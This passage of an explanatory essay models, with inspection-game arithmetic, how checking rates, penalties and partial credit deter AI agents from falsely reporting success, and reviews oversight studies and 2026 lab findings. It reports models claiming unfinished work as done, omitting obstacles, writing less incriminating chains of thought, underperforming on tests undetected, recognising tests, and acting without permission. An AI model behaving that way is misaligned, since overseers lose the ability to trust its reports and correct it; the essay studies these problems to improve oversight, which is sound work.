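If most reports go unchecked, the threat of a large penalty might still keep a system honest. Economists study this as an *inspection game*. In the earlier comparison of payoffs, an agent has failed at its task and earns nothing by admitting it. If *c* is the checking rate and *k* the chance that a check exposes a lie, lying has a lower expected payoff than admitting failure when the penalty is more than 1/(*ck*) − 1 times the reward.

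| Checking rate | Penalty needed if a check exposes 90% of lies | Penalty needed if it exposes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 times the reward | 2.3 times |
| 20% | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| 5% | 21 times | 66 times |
| 1% | 110 times | 332 times |

Legal Reader reports just over $1.15 million in recorded US fines for AI-generated errors, which averages about $1,000 per case across the 1,100 US cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Some lawyers have also faced suspension. The fines fall on the lawyer or litigant, and there is no consequence for the model that made up the citation unless its developer trains against such fabrication.

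Raising the penalty has a drawback besides the risk of punishing honest reports by mistake. If the penalty works, lies become rare, checks stop finding anything and the checker loses interest, at which point lying pays again. In the standard solution of the game, both sides settle somewhere in between. The checker checks just often enough to make lying earn nothing on average, and lies stay just common enough to make checking worthwhile. The share of reports that are false is then

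cost of a check ÷ (*k* × loss from an accepted lie)

Suppose a check takes an hour and exposes half of all lies, and an accepted lie wastes 20 hours. One report in ten will be false. That share doesn't depend on the penalty for lying, so doubling the penalty lets the checker check less often but doesn't reduce lying. An AI checker that exposes just as many lies in six minutes would cut the share of false reports to one in 100. Quick checks are therefore more valuable than harsh punishment, as long as models don't learn to get past the quick checker.

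The checker can also avoid this problem by committing in advance to a fixed rate of checks and keeping to it even when nothing turns up. Bodkin and colleagues propose something like this for AI companies, with audits in which staff must explain, without AI help, work that AI did for them. A failed audit would halt any release that depends on the work, and a team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Auditors could normally skip an audit that looked unnecessary, but they would have to carry out every randomly selected one.

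## Doing the sum for weaker and stronger systems

A fixed rate of checks deters lying only if lies are likely to fail them. The example below combines the rate of checks with the chance that a lie passes one, for an agent whose honest attempts at a task succeed half the time. The agent can report truthfully on its attempt, or claim to have finished when it hasn't.

All the inputs are illustrative. The system gets a reward *R* if its claim of success is accepted, nothing if it admits failure, and a penalty *P* if it is caught lying. An examined report faces 20 questions, each with the same independent chance of exposing a lie. Honest reports always pass, and the sum ignores the computing used.

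### From 15 rewards to 504

At a contradiction rate of 5%, a lie survives one question 95% of the time and all 20 questions 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. At a contradiction rate of 0.1%, it survives all 20 questions 0.999²⁰ = 98% of the time.

Now let the checker examine only 5% of reports. At the higher contradiction rate, the chance of exposing a given lie is 0.05 × 0.64 = 3.2%, so the lie passes 96.8% of the time. An honest agent earns 0.5*R* on average, and honesty pays when

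0.5*R* > 0.968*R* − 0.032*P*

which means that *P* must be more than about 15 times *R*. At the lower contradiction rate, the chance of exposure is 0.05 × 0.0198 = 0.099%, and honesty pays when

0.5*R* > 0.99901*R* − 0.00099*P*

which requires a penalty of about 504 times *R*.

These two figures compare honesty with faking the work from the start. But an agent can also make a real attempt and lie only if it fails, as in the inspection game. The last column of the table gives the penalty needed to deter that lie.

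| Reports examined | Contradiction rate | Chance that a lie passes | Penalty that deters faking from the start | Penalty that deters lying after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 36% | none needed | 0.6 times the reward |
| All | 0.1% | 98% | 24 times | 49 times |
| 5% | 5% | 96.8% | 15 times | 30 times |
| 5% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 504 times | 1,009 times |

A developer who set the penalty at 15 times the reward would therefore get an agent that works hard and lies about its failures. That policy earns about 0.74*R* on average, compared with 0.5*R* for honesty.

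The contradiction rate affects the penalty most in this example, mainly because it changes the most. Cutting it to a fiftieth multiplies the penalty by about 35, from 15 to 504 rewards. Cutting the checking rate from 100% to 5% multiplies the penalty by 21, from 24 to 504.

A proportional increase in the checking rate lowers the penalty at least as much as the same increase in the contradiction rate or the number of questions. Doubling the checking rate cuts the penalty from 15 rewards to about 7, while doubling either of the others cuts it only to about 10. An examination already exposes 64% of these lies, so better questions can catch only the remaining 36%. Even with questions that exposed every lie, the penalty would still be 9 rewards if the checker examined only one report in 20. Against the more consistent liar, doubling any of the three roughly halves the penalty.

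An examination would need about 1,025 questions to expose 64% of lies at a contradiction rate of 0.1%. No human auditor would ask that many about one report, though an AI checker might. Even 1,025 might not be enough, because a lie that remains undetected after 500 questions is probably well constructed.

Assuming that honest reports always pass also lowers the penalty needed. Suppose an honest claim of success fails each question half as often as a lie does, and the checker punishes both alike when they fail. The penalties that deter faking from the start then rise from 15 to 22 rewards and from 504 to 673.

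### Partial credit for an honest failure

Another way to encourage honesty is to reward the agent for admitting failure. If an admission earns half the full reward, an honest agent averages 0.75*R*, and the penalties needed to deter faking from the start fall from 15*R* to 7*R* and from 504*R* to 251*R*. The next table gives the penalties needed to deter lying after a failure, again with 5% of reports examined.

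| Credit for admitting failure | Contradiction rate of 5% | Contradiction rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 times the reward | 1,009 times |
| Half the reward | 15 times | 504 times |
| 90% of the reward | 2 times | 100 times |

If there is no penalty, the credit divided by the reward must be at least the fraction of lies that pass, which is 96.8% or 99.9% here.

Credit that generous gives the agent little reason to do the work. With 90% credit, an honest attempt earns 0.95*R* on average, and giving up earns 0.9*R*. If the attempt takes computing worth more than 0.05*R*, the agent does better by reporting failure without trying. "I couldn't do it" may then become the false report that needs checking. A checker can limit this by giving credit for an admission only when it comes with evidence of a serious attempt, such as a log of what the agent tried. A separate reward for confessions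 avoids the problem because it is the same whether the agent honestly reports a success or a failure.

### Which inputs change with capability

A more capable agent may lie more consistently, but it may also have less to lie about, and its checker may be better too. The next table adds these changes one at a time.

| Situation, with each row adding to the one above | Penalty that deters faking from the start | Penalty that deters lying after a failure |
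|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts succeed 50% of the time, contradiction rate 5%, 5% of reports examined | 15 times the reward | 30 times |
| Contradiction rate falls to 0.1% | 504 times | 1,009 times |
| Honest attempts succeed 95% of the time | 49 times | 1,009 times |
| Checker examines every report | 1.5 times | 49 times |
| Checker asks 1,025 questions instead of 20 | none needed | 0.6 times |

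Greater skill at the task cuts the first penalty to about a tenth but doesn't change the second. An agent that fails less often still gains as much from lying about each failure. But if it lies after every failure, it makes a false claim on 5% of tasks instead of 50%. A stronger system could therefore lie much less often while each lie became harder to deter.

The improvement in the third row also depends on the agent getting the same tasks as before, but people tend to give better agents harder work. Even the best models fail half the time on tasks as long as their METR time horizon, so the 50% in the first row may be about right for any agent working at the limit of its ability.

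The last two rows depend on the checker. AI checkers can examine more reports, but it is less clear whether their questions would still expose a more capable model's lies.

### Whether checkers keep up

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured whether greater general ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. From the results, they gave each model two *Elo scores* per game, one for each role. Chess uses the same system, and a player 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. The researchers then compared these scores with the models' general Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

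| Game | The Houdini's aim | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers, who discuss and vote | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win a judge over to its assigned answer | Guard (the judge) | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from the company that built it | Guard | 9.4% |

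Mafia is the closest of the four games to sustained deception, because the guilty player must keep up a false identity over several rounds of discussion. Both sides played better as general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability favours the liar even when the checker improves at the same pace. When the checker is 400 points behind, the Houdini has a large estimated advantage in every game except debate, where a judge could be right 50% of the time by guessing.

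In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked. Among working programs, stronger models' backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than weaker models' were. So even the game that looks worst for the checker provides no evidence that these models got better at hiding things as they became more capable.

Engels and colleagues projected these percentages from straight lines fitted to the game results, assuming that the lines continue. They also assumed that overseers use the best possible chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 80% of the time give 64% overall. Longer chains help when ability favours the Guard, and a single step is best when the Houdini has a large advantage. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won little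 more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% must apply to models beyond those tested.

The researchers also had to instruct the models to deceive, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. A win rate can't replace the contradiction rate in the sum, because a villager may vote for the right suspect without catching anyone in a contradiction.

There seem to be no comparable measurements on models from 2026. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) builds on this work with a theory of how to allocate oversight, which it describes as missing from the earlier results. It argues that a model reviewing its own output has less capacity left for producing work, and that the incentives favour producing.

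There is also little sign that developers use the more elaborate methods. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. Simple monitoring is spreading faster. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. If a monitor's reading counts as a check, the checking rate for those internal uses is close to 100%, but this doesn't show how many lies the monitor catches.

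### Whether larger models lie more

Comparisons across models don't show a steady trend in honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Among open models, larger ones tended to know more facts but were not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's statements matched its beliefs 74.2% of the time when it answered directly and 69.0% when it reasoned first. But reasoning made models more honest in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas.

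*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) examined deception on ordinary questions, where nobody asked the model to lie. Larger and newer models generally deceived less, but there were clear exceptions, such as GPT-4.1, which scored higher than the older GPT-4o on a measure of deceptive intention. When problems were too hard for them, some models guessed, some made things up, and one, phi-4, tended to deceive.

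Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often nine models pretended to comply with harmful requests while giving useless answers, and how often they lied under pressure. The correlation between the two was −0.27, which is not statistically significant. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5. A developer who finds that a new model lies less on one test therefore can't assume that it lies less on another.

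### What laboratories found in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test on coding tasks, Sol made false claims in its final message, such as claims to have completed or verified something, about four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the task called for a web search but the search tool didn't work, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

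The second result is probably better evidence of more honest reporting, because no amount of skill would have made the search tool work. On the coding tasks, Astra may have had fewer failures to cover up. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its standard instructions against deception, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found about 53% fewer cases of more serious misbehaviour than with Sol. It identified these cases by having the models' chains of thought judged, but it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there and has more control over what it writes. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Astra revealing less in its chain of thought rather than behaving better. When OpenAI pushed Astra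 to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Lies may therefore have become both rarer and harder to catch.

The next model did worse. On 28 September, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was reportedly more deceptive, was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

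Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, used milder words in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. She said the model had improved on "model laziness" but had fallen short on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The partial-credit example shows how these two aims could conflict, since rewards that discourage giving up also discourage honest admissions of failure. Whether that happened here is unknown. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and then train the model by rewarding correct behaviour. That training will work only as well as the graders can recognise an incomplete report.

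OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), in a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". As with the unmentioned tampering in Roger's example, a model that omits an obstacle has no story to keep consistent until somebody asks about it.

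The new GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a low rate of deception in tests harder to trust. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a report on an OpenAI post from December, adds that using adversarial AI agents to search for misbehaviour doesn't reveal how often it happens in real use. The results depend on how much access and computing power those agents have.

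### Frequency and cost

These findings concern how often models deceive. They give little information about how much effort deception takes or how likely it is to fail, because the frequency also depends on rewards, penalties and how often the model has something to hide. In the worked example, with 5% of reports examined and a contradiction rate of 5%, an agent that always chose the policy with the higher expected reward would lie about every failure at a penalty of 29 rewards and about none at 31, even though the consistency of its lies hadn't changed.

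A laboratory could measure how hard it is for a model to keep a lie consistent with tests much like the ones it already runs. After a model falsely claims to have finished a coding task, the testers would ask it 20 questions about the work and record which question, if any, exposed the lie. They would put the same questions to models that had honestly reported success, to see how often honest accounts fail, and compare how many tokens of reasoning the two groups used. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the contradiction rate is closer to 5% or 0.1%, and whether it falls as models improve. Vaugrante and colleagues did a small version of this, with one follow-up question and models from 2024.
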